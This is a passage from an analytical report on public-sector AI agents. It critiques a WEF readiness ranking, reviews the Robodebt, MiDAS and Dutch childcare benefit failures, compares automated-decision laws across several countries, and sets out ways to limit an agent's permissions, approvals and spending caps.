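A risk matrix scores both how likely an agent is to make a mistake and how serious the consequences would be, but the framework scores only the consequences. The score for automation potential may partly reflect likelihood, since the Forum gives higher scores to work that software can do reliably. But no score records an expected error rate, and the experts could hardly have supplied one for an agent that doesn't exist yet. An office will need to measure the error rate on its own cases.

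### Who gave the scores

These problems would matter less if outsiders could see how the experts reached their judgements. The Forum says that a team of specialists scored the functions and that practitioners reviewed the results and reconciled differences. It doesn't say how many specialists scored the functions or how often they disagreed before the reconciliation.

Agreement between scorers is easy to measure. Two or more people score the same functions without consulting each other, and a standard statistic compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. A difference of a sixth of a point might mean something if independent scorers had nearly always given the same number, but it would mean very little if they had often been a point apart. Discussion produces a single agreed score in both cases, so readers can't tell from the final table which case applies.

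The acknowledgements list 17 experts who contributed interviews and advice. Seven work for companies that sell technology or consulting: two for HCLSoftware and one each for ServiceNow, Salesforce, HP, Scale AI and Capgemini, which also co-wrote the report. Five work for governments or public agencies, and the others come from the World Bank, the University of Oxford and the Global Government Technology Centre, a partner in the project. It makes sense to consult suppliers, who know a great deal about connecting agents to old databases. But the list includes nobody from an audit office, an ombudsman, a trade union or an organisation of benefit claimants, whose views on staff resistance and unfairness might have been different.

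This doesn't prove that the scores are too generous, and the report doesn't specify which of the 17 saw them. An office can reduce the same risk in its own scoring by including an auditor and someone who handles appeals, and by keeping each person's scores from before the discussion.

The first of the report's five strategic recommendations, to prioritise public services, relies on the mistaken claim that two-thirds of public services functions are in the high area. Public services functions do score better than the rest, with 20% high and 67% high or medium, against 13% and 45% elsewhere. But the category also includes eligibility assessment, inter-agency service orchestration and grant allocation, which all have scores among the ten worst on the list. The recommendation is therefore poor advice unless it specifies which functions to start with.

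### Three systems that went wrong

A composite indicator should also match events in the world. The OECD's handbook suggests comparing it with something measurable that it ought to predict. For example, a business climate score should correlate with the number of new firms. A readiness score should predict whether agents succeed or fail in each function, but there are too few deployments to test this. A rough substitute is to check where the framework would have placed the work involved in three well-known failures of older automated systems.

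From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the income benefit claimants had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, the system could spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and assume the person had earned that amount in each. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The government then demanded repayment and left it to the claimant to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years before. It raised unlawful debts of about A$1.7 billion against more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

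The closest function is benefit calculation, which ranks 12th with a readiness score of 1.50. Recovering the money resembles revenue collection, which ranks 28th with a score of 1.00. Both scores count as medium.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent questionnaires when they differed. If a claimant didn't answer, or gave an answer the software treated as suspicious, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount. The state wrongly accused about 40,000 people. When it reviewed about 22,000 of the findings MiDAS had made on its own, about 93% were wrong.

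An office that looked up fraud detection would find it ranked 13th, with a medium score of 1.33. But a formal finding of fraud also results from an investigation, and investigation and evidence management ranks 66th, with a score of −0.50.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Officials demanded that families repay whole years of childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. For part of this period, a self-learning model selected which applications officials should check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An early official estimate was about 26,000 affected parents, and the government later recognised many more. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

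Choosing which applications to check is again fraud detection, so it would rate medium. Deciding whether the parents were entitled to the money is eligibility assessment, which ranks 61st with a score of −0.17.

The framework does reasonably well at keeping these functions out of the high area. But the medium area is supposed to contain work with manageable complexity, and fraud detection is only one point on the potential score away from the high area. A veto at 3.00 would have caught it, but neither veto would have caught benefit calculation, whose risk score is 2.33.

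The cases also show that a readiness score depends heavily on how an office labels a system's function. MiDAS would get a medium score if its managers described it as fraud detection, but one of the worst on the list if they described it as investigating people and ruling on their guilt. Managers who want approval will prefer the first description. It is safer to list every function the system takes over, including the final decision, and use the worst score.

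This comparison supports only limited conclusions. None of the three systems was an AI agent. Robodebt relied on data matching and a simple average, MiDAS mostly followed programmed rules, and the Dutch model picked cases for officials to decide. A well-designed agent might have asked for the missing payslips before calculating a debt. The three cases are also famous because they failed. Many governments have automated benefit calculations for decades without a scandal, and a proper test would include those cases too.

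Much of the fault lay in law and policy rather than software. Australian ministers and officials used a method of calculating debts that had no legal basis. Dutch officials and courts long read the law as requiring full repayment even for minor errors, and officials would have ruined many families even without a model. Scoring higher on data quality or integration would not have corrected either mistake. None of the framework's nine criteria covers whether the rule the agent will apply is lawful, and an agent would apply an unlawful rule faster and to more people.

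### The authors' reply

The people behind the framework can reply to many of these objections that they never meant governments to rely so heavily on the scores. In its methodology, the Forum describes the three areas as an aid to setting priorities and sequencing work, and doesn't claim sharp boundaries between them. It calls the scores global estimates with "limited direct applicability" to particular places, and tells governments to repeat the scoring with local knowledge. Ommundsen accepts that no global framework can tell a government exactly what to do, and Capgemini calls the assessment "a starting point, not a prescription".

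This is a fair defence of the individual scores, but a weaker one of the headline claim that half of all functions are suitable. If the boundaries aren't sharp, we would expect many functions to be close to a boundary, and an office that reads 1.67 as "probably worth a look" won't be badly misled. The headline claim needs a sharp boundary at 1.0, and the authors have repeated the claim in the report, in Ommundsen's article and in Capgemini's publicity.

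Differences between local and global scores are also hard to interpret in practice. The Forum argues that they are valuable because they show a government where it has an advantage or faces a barrier. Suppose an office gives identity verification a readiness of 1.33, against the Forum's 1.00. The difference might come from better data, less resistance among staff or a more relaxed view of privacy, and these have very different implications. To find out, the office would need the Forum's nine scores for that function, but the report gives only three averages. The difference could also come from a single scorer who was one point more optimistic about potential.

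An office can still use the ranking to draw up a shortlist. It should then score each shortlisted function itself on the nine criteria, write down a reason for each score, and check whether changing any one score by a point would change the decision. If it would, the office needs better evidence on that criterion, not a more precise readiness score, before it commits money.

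## Adjusting the scores to local conditions and checking what the law allows

The framework's scores describe a typical administration, so an office has to adjust them before relying on them. An official looks at conditions across the whole organisation, works out which of the nine scoring criteria they affect, and scores the function again. The official also has to check separately what the law allows, because a legal prohibition applies however good the new score is.

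### The nine local factors

The World Economic Forum lists nine conditions that a government should assess before it looks at any single function, but doesn't specify which scoring criteria each condition affects. Most of the links are easy to work out.

| Local factor | What the office needs to find out | Scoring criterion it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Digital maturity | Are services already online, and have staff managed a large technical change before? | Technical integration |
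| Data infrastructure | Are the records structured, standardised and accessible? | Data type and quality |
| Cloud readiness | Do security and procurement rules let the office run an agent in the cloud? | Technical integration |
| Workforce capabilities | Can staff or a trusted partner build, connect and manage an agent? | None directly |
| Funding | Can the office pay now for savings that come later? | None directly |
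| Political mandate and leadership | Will leaders support the change and protect staff if an experiment fails? | Internal resistance |
| Legal and regulatory clarity | Do officials know what they may automate and who is liable for mistakes? | Privacy and data issues, in part |
| Citizen acceptance | Does the public trust AI in this service? | None directly |
| Local suppliers | Can the office buy proven products and expertise nearby? | None directly |

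Four of the nine have no obvious place in the score. The criterion for resistance, for example, covers staff and managers but not the public. An office should record these four separately, since a lack of money or engineers can stop a project whatever the function's score. Low digital maturity can make a project easier as well as harder, because a less advanced government may have no old systems to connect.

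The office then scores each shortlisted function again. The Forum suggests asking where the biggest operational problems are, which legal constraints apply, how the public sees AI, and whether agencies have technical interfaces for exchanging data. It recommends planning how to reduce risks before rescoring, which tempts officials to lower the risk scores because of safeguards that are only planned. It is safer to count only safeguards that already work. Evidence also helps more than discussion. For example, an official who wants to change the data score could take 100 recent files and count how many have missing or contradictory information.

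The Forum recommends reviewing the scores every year, and more often for active projects.

### How a shared data exchange changes one score

Some countries have a shared data exchange, such as Estonia's X-Road, that lets agencies query each other's registers. A benefits office can use it to look up a claimant's income in the tax register instead of asking for payslips and typing in the figures.

Eligibility assessment should gain a lot from the exchange, since it depends on facts that other agencies hold. The framework gives it 2.67 for implementation challenges, an average that could come from a 3 for data, a 3 for integration and a 2 for resistance. Suppose the exchange cuts the data score to 2 and the integration score to 1.

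| | Global estimate | With the exchange | With the exchange and a higher privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type and quality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical integration | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal resistance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Implementation challenges (average) | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Risk and ethical impact | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Complexity | 3.17 | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| Potential | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Readiness | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

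Readiness rises by half a point, but the function stays well inside the low area. The exchange also lets the agent see far more personal information, and an error in one register will reach every office that uses it. The last column accounts for these side effects. If the experts gave privacy a 3 and the local scorers raise it to 4, the office loses a third of the gain.

Eligibility assessment has such a high risk score that better technology alone can't move it out of the low area. Even with perfect data, effortless integration and no resistance from staff, its readiness would be only 0.67. Case tracking, which follows a file from one step to the next, would benefit more from the same investment. Cutting its data and integration scores by one point each would raise its readiness from 1.50 to 1.83, which is in the high area.

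### Why a legal limit can't be part of the score

Only one of the nine criteria, privacy and data issues, explicitly covers regulatory constraints. Raising that score from 1 to 4 lowers readiness by half a point. A function with a readiness score of 2.17 would drop to 1.67 and still count as high readiness, even if a statute reserved the decision for an official.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats legal requirements as hard limits. The law can restrict the data and systems an agent may use, and it can reserve certain decisions for people. Other legal duties apply whether a person or an agent decides. As Rystrøm and colleagues note, administrative law in most democracies requires reasons for consequential decisions, so an agent whose reasons nobody can reconstruct would be a problem even in a country with no rules on automation.

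The office should check what the law allows for each decision within a function, because the law may treat those decisions differently. Benefit calculation, for example, includes correcting a claimant's address, raising an award and cutting one. The table below compares the main rules as of October 2026. The text after it covers Canada's system, which is more elaborate.

| Rule | What it forbids | Human involvement | Status |
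|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | Fully automated administrative acts that no legal provision permits, or that involve discretion | An official must take part if either condition fails | In force since 2017 |
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from three exceptions | Meaningful involvement, unless an exception applies | In force since 2018 |
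| EU, AI Act | High-risk systems that don't meet its requirements | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Solely automated significant decisions without safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data | A person must intervene if the individual asks | In force since February 2026 |
| US, memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact federal AI without minimum safeguards, unless an official grants a waiver | Oversight in proportion to the risk, and human review of appeals where appropriate | Agencies had to comply by April 2026 |
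| Australia, Privacy Act amendments | Using programs in significant decisions without disclosing it in the privacy policy | None | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

### Germany and the European Union

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG), a machine may issue an administrative act entirely by itself only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit. Discretion means the authority may choose what to do even when an applicant meets the conditions. A margin of judgement means it may interpret a vague legal term, such as a candidate's "aptitude", with only limited review by the courts.

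The café's permit for pavement tables would probably fail this test. German road laws generally leave such permits to the authority's discretion, so an official would have to decide. An agent could still prepare the file, which Section 35a does not restrict because it applies only to acts that a machine issues without any official. The medium score for licence issuance does not reflect the need for an official to decide.

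Social benefits have their own rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It permits fully automated decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. If a claimant writes in a comment box that her son moved out halfway through the month, the office must take this into account even if its software reads only the numbered fields. An agent that understands free text might meet this duty better than older software, but the office would have to test that.

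Across the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public office will usually need such a law, since someone who depends on a benefit can't freely refuse consent.

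A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an official approves it at the end. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation that officials nearly always follow. The Dutch data protection regulator expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, so officials should check the current text before relying on an exception.

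The AI Act adds duties that depend on a system's purpose. Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. This would include an agent that cuts someone's benefit after their income changes. Systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment can be exempt from the high-risk label, unless they profile people. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to it.

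Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require an official to approve every benefit decision, so an agent could comply with it and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, similarly notes in its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) that the AI Act and the data protection law for those institutions provide for human intervention in different contexts.

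The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An office that buys an agent today will probably still be using it then, so the contract should include the Article 14 requirements.

### The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia

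The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that an organisation may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on almost any of the usual legal grounds. To do so, it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A claimant might therefore deal with an official only if she asks to after the decision has been made.

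Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. If a decision relies even partly on health information, as many disability benefit decisions do, a public office needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. An office could therefore be free to let an agent decide claims for one benefit but have very little freedom to do so for another, although both involve the same function.

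*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, identifies two legal roles for human review in this system. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a compliance task in its own right. For a decision not to count as solely automated, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and these may change which decisions count as solely automated.

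The 2025 Act doesn't settle whether a particular public body has the power to let a machine decide. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make social security decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Offices in other fields should look for a similar provision.

In the United States, federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Many uses in benefits fall under this definition, even if an official checks the output. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. If an agency can't comply, it must stop using the system, unless its chief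 AI officer waives the requirement. The memorandum doesn't bind state governments, which run unemployment insurance, so it wouldn't have applied to Michigan's MiDAS.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose it in their privacy policies if they use a program to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. The policy must describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information involved. These decisions can include granting or refusing a benefit. The rule doesn't require a human to be involved, or require the organisation to tell a claimant that a program decided her case. It is a modest response to Robodebt, since the royal commission into that scheme recommended a broader legal framework for automated decisions.

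Australian offices also have to consider whether an agent's output is legally a decision. In the 2018 Pintarich case, a majority of the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Unless a statute authorises the machine to decide, a letter telling a claimant about her award might have no legal force.

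### Canada's impact levels

Canada links the required human involvement to a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients or help officers make them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

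Before a system goes live, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

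| Level | Expected impact | Score | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, usually brief and reversible | 0–25% | The system alone | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate, probably short-term and reversible | 26–50% | The system alone | Nobody in particular |
| III | High, ongoing and sometimes hard to reverse | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
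| IV | Very high, often irreversible | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the directive. The Government of Canada amended the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Human involvement still rises with the level, but departments should take the exact wording from the amended directive. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which a human overrides the system, then use those records to correct faults.

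Good safeguards can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points for mitigation, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a hypothetical benefits system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays at Level III, and an official must make every final decision. With 62 it passes the 80% threshold, its risk score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system may decide alone at Level II. The department fills in the form itself, so one extra point in its own scoring can remove the requirement for an official's decision. Any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 points could drop from Level III to Level II in this way.

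The weights could also keep a system with serious effects below Level III. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision would score 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 26 more from the other sections to reach that level. In practice, it would probably get them, since a system with such serious effects would use a lot of personal data. But the human safeguard shouldn't depend on how the department answers questions about data.

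The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. A team that knows little about its system can therefore end up with a lower impact level than a team that has studied the same system. An office that borrows the questionnaire should reverse this rule and choose the highest-scoring option until it knows the answer.

The Canadian method still avoids one weakness of the readiness score. Answers to the risk questions can raise the score but not lower it, so a department can't offset harm to applicants by expecting large savings. Departments must also consult their legal services at the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything.

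### How well departments comply

Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, but systems at Levels II to IV must also go through peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A department that ignores the directive can face any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. An applicant who wants to challenge a decision must use whatever appeal or complaint procedure the service already has.

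The number of published assessments suggests that compliance is patchy. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario counted about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Some of these uses may not have needed one, because the directive excludes test systems, systems from before April 2020 and tools that play no part in decisions about clients. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the missing assessments were required.

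A department can also decide that a tool falls outside the directive. Canada's immigration officers use Chinook, which displays many visa applications together so they can work faster. The immigration department says Chinook doesn't make or recommend decisions and therefore needs no assessment. Critics reply that the way a tool presents a file can influence the officer who decides it. Agents that summarise cases are likely to raise the same dispute, and the critics have a reasonable argument because the directive's wording on systems that support decisions is broad.

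### One visa system under both methods

In a published assessment, the immigration department rated another system at Level II, or moderate impact. The system uses patterns from past decisions to sort visitor visa applications from abroad into simple and complicated ones. It can automatically approve the eligibility part of the simplest applications, but an officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. Officers review all other applications in full, and the system can't refuse anyone.

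Deciding whether someone qualifies for a visa is eligibility assessment, which is in the low area of the 70-function ranking, so a government that followed the ranking would have postponed the project.

The results differ because the ranking covers all of eligibility assessment, including refusals and disputed cases, while the Canadian assessment covers one system that makes only favourable decisions in easy cases. The ranking helps a government decide which activities to examine first. The Canadian assessment determines which safeguards a particular design needs, including whether an official must make the final decision. It doesn't determine whether the department should build the system, since even a Level IV project can go ahead with the Treasury Board's approval.

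Neither method shows whether the visa system sorts people fairly. An applicant it sends to an officer hasn't been refused, but she may wait longer than someone it approves automatically. If past officers were unduly suspicious of applicants from her country, the system could have learned to send those applicants to the slower queue more often. To find out, the department would have to compare waiting times and outcomes between groups after the system goes live.

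## Setting the limits of what the agent may do

Canada's visa system can approve the eligibility part of a simple application, but it can't refuse anyone. Someone had to define that limit before programmers could build it. An office that wants bounded autonomy needs a specification that lists, for every step of the work, what the agent may read, what it may change and how much, and which actions must wait for an official.

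A hypothetical benefits office recalculates 10,000 awards a month after claimants report changes such as a new job, a higher rent or a child leaving home. One claimant reports that her employer has cut her hours. The office wants an agent to do as much of this work as it safely can.

### Capability, reach and permission

The office should first establish the agent's capability, meaning what the underlying model can do well. It may be able to read a payslip, find the relevant rule and draft a clear letter. Reach is what the agent's tools let it change, and whether anyone can undo the change. A model that can write a perfect payment instruction can't pay anyone unless the office has connected it to the payment system. Permission is what the agent may do alone. The office could connect the agent to the award database and still require an official to approve every reduction.

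An agent's capability, reach and autonomy can vary separately. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little reach, while one that can use dozens of systems but asks before every action has wide reach and little autonomy. When a supplier swaps in a better model, the agent's capability rises immediately, but its permissions should stay the same until someone decides to change them.

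### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the agent's user. It treats the level as a design decision, so a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before each action, and a weak one to work alone on a simple, narrow task.

| Role | What the person does | Control the design must include | Example in the benefits office |
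|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single tasks | The person starts or approves each action | An officer asks for a summary of a tenancy agreement |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | An officer checks the rent while the agent checks the income |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent asks which of two payslips shows normal hours |
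| Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears blockages | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | An officer approves a cut before it takes effect |
| Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off-switch | The agent looks up incomes and a supervisor reads the logs |

Feng and colleagues consider the operator role suitable for high-stakes expert work, and the approver role for work with many lower-stakes decisions. They suspect that the risks of the observer role outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it may be justified where the agent can't affect the outside world.

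An office that borrows these levels should change two details. It should specify that any approver must be an official, because the "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent. It should also let the observer intervene, since the observer in this scheme can only read logs and switch the agent off. Safin and Balta, who adapted the levels for regulated work, made this second change, and it suits a benefits office better.

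Feng and colleagues also propose a way to find the least human involvement an agent needs to perform well enough. Testers set a pass mark, such as 98% of awards correct, and first run the agent on test cases without any help. If it falls short, they let a person approve or reject its actions, then let the person give advice as well, and so on until the agent passes. Nobody had tried this method when the paper was written. It also measures only performance, so passing does not establish whether an agent that calculates cuts accurately should be allowed to impose them without a human.

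### Keeping permission below capability

The oil company ExxonMobil assesses what an agent can do separately from what it may do, according to *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest autonomy it could receive. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, choose a lower level of autonomy. If even the lowest level is too risky, the team has to redesign the system.

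The levels of allowed autonomy run from A1 to A5, and each has an informal name:

- **A1, hands on:** the agent does a single task each time a person calls it.
- **A2, instructions on:** the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, eyes on:** the agent carries out a workflow under supervision. Its actions need a person's approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other way to limit the damage.
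- **A4, mind on:** people set the goals and constraints beforehand and don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
- **A5, mind off:** people set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them.

Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. In both of their examples, the company kept the agent one level below what it could do. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4 but works at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

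These examples illustrate the method but don't test it, since the paper reports no error rates and doesn't compare the same agents at other levels. Zheng and colleagues also rely on the company's existing risk questionnaire to determine whether a risk is acceptable, which is the decisive question. A benefits office would need its own legal and risk staff to make that judgment.

The numbers in the two schemes don't match. A level 4 agent in Feng's scheme asks before taking consequential actions, whereas an A4 agent takes them without asking. A contract that specifies only "level 4 autonomy" could be read either way, so the office should describe the official's role in words.

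### Approval doesn't make an action reversible

Safin and Balta divide reach, which they call "agency", into five levels:

1. The agent works only on text that someone gives it.
2. It can use safe internal tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but change nothing in them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
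5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and updates to an official register.

The last two levels differ only in reversibility, which Safin and Balta treat as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Requiring an official's approval makes a payment to the wrong bank account less likely, but if the official does approve one, the money is as hard to recover as if the agent had sent it alone.

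To make mistakes easier to undo, the office has to change the action itself. One method is write staging, in which the agent saves a new award as a pending record that has no effect until someone confirms it. If the award is wrong, an official can delete the pending record without touching the real one. This only helps if there is a check before confirmation, because a system that automatically confirms every pending award at midnight only delays mistakes by a few hours.

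It is also easy to class too many actions as reversible. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They class the email as reversible, partly because a human recipient would notice a misdirected item. That is reasonable for an invoice, but much less so for a medical letter, because the wrong person has then already read it. The benefits office could correct a mistaken increase in its database the next morning, but by then the claimant may have signed a lease she can't afford without it. The office should consider whether the claimant could undo what she did because of the mistake, as well as whether it could correct the database.

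Reach and autonomy also limit each other. When an agent works alone, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so Safin and Balta argue that it should have less power to cause harm. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries can run unsupervised, while one that can file final documents may still be useful if an official triggers each step. Their diagram of this trade-off has no measurements, so an office can't use it to work out how much autonomy a particular reduction in reach would justify.

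A risk rating for the whole agent doesn't settle this either. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including system reach, reversibility and how many people a failure could harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier, which is the kind of veto the readiness score lacks. However, access to regulated data also scores 3, so an agent that reads claimants' protected records would be in the top tier whether it drafts letters or stops payments. The office can use the rating to see that an agent needs care, but it still has to set limits for each step.

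### What Singapore and the World Economic Forum ask for

Two frameworks from 2026 can help set these limits. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January. It gives advice in four areas: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and informing and training users. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

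IMDA advises organisations to assess the range of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible and how independently the agent works. Organisations should then restrict its tools and access to other systems, give it an identity that makes its actions traceable, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale, so it concentrates human attention on these approvals. Its examples of actions needing approval include a payment above a predefined amount, which each organisation chooses. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA issued a revised version of this guidance that adds access controls, guardrails, human approvals and logging to the usual components of an agent.

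The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with Capgemini and published a month after the ranking of functions, is closer to a form that an office can fill in. Its central document is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, or ACAP. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so an agent that both recalculates awards and answers enquiries would need two. The profile has seven sections:

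- the agent's identity and scope
- the workflow, data and jurisdictions
- its authority, and the events that have serious consequences
- the controls that enforce its limits
- the evidence it needs for release or for more authority
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- sign-offs and dates for renewal

The section on authority sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also contains a register of consequential events. For each event, the office records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check must come first, who approves it and where to escalate a problem. The office can't move from design to implementation until the owner of the deployment and the person accountable for its risks have both approved the draft.

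The playbook is much more specific than the Forum's earlier remarks on bounded autonomy, but the Forum describes it as an early contribution that will need revision. It is also written for organisations in general. A company can usually decide which risks to accept on a customer's behalf, but a benefits office has claimants who can't go elsewhere. The playbook also doesn't specify values for the limits, so an office could complete all seven sections and still set them far too high.

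### Filling in the limits

The benefits office could start by limiting what the agent may read. While the agent works on the claimant's reduced hours, it needs her file and her entries in the income and tenancy registers, but not her neighbour's file or her full medical history. Reading ranks below every kind of outside change on Safin and Balta's scale, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. The danger grows if the agent can also send messages, because it could then disclose what it reads. The office should therefore decide on read access and outgoing channels together.

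The next step is to list the actions the agent may take. The agent might be free to look up incomes, calculate awards and save them as pending. It might need approval to reduce an award. It should have no way to change a claimant's bank details, delete records or start recovering a debt. Anything missing from the list should count as prohibited, in line with the playbook's default of giving an agent as few privileges as possible.

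The agent also shouldn't be able to change the benefit rules. Although a rule is easy to change back, a wrong one could alter thousands of awards before anyone corrected it. Safin and Balta describe a tool for matching applicants to public funding, in which an agent turns each programme's written criteria into executable rules without anyone signing off each one. That may be tolerable in a tool that only suggests where to apply.

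Value and volume caps limit the damage from errors that every other limit misses. Ten thousand recalculations a month is about 480 per working day, so a cap of 600 a day would rarely interrupt normal work. Suppose the office pays 60,000 people, and a fault makes the agent reopen all their awards in one night and overpay each by £40 a month. The mistake would cost £2.4 million a month without a cap, but only £24,000 a month with one, because the agent would have to stop after 600 awards.

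The office needs to limit both the size of each change and the total change to one person's award over, say, three months. If the only limit is £100 a month on each increase, the agent could add £90 three times in a week. The playbook also suggests spending caps and rate limits to control the agent's own running costs, since an agent that keeps replanning or calling the same tool can run up a large bill.

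Permissions should also expire. The agent can have access to the claimant's tax record only while her case is open. Its overall authorisation might lapse after six months unless the agent's owner renews it. If everyone forgets, the agent stops, which is safer than letting it keep its access by default. The office should also limit what the agent retains between cases, so that one claimant's details don't appear in another's case.

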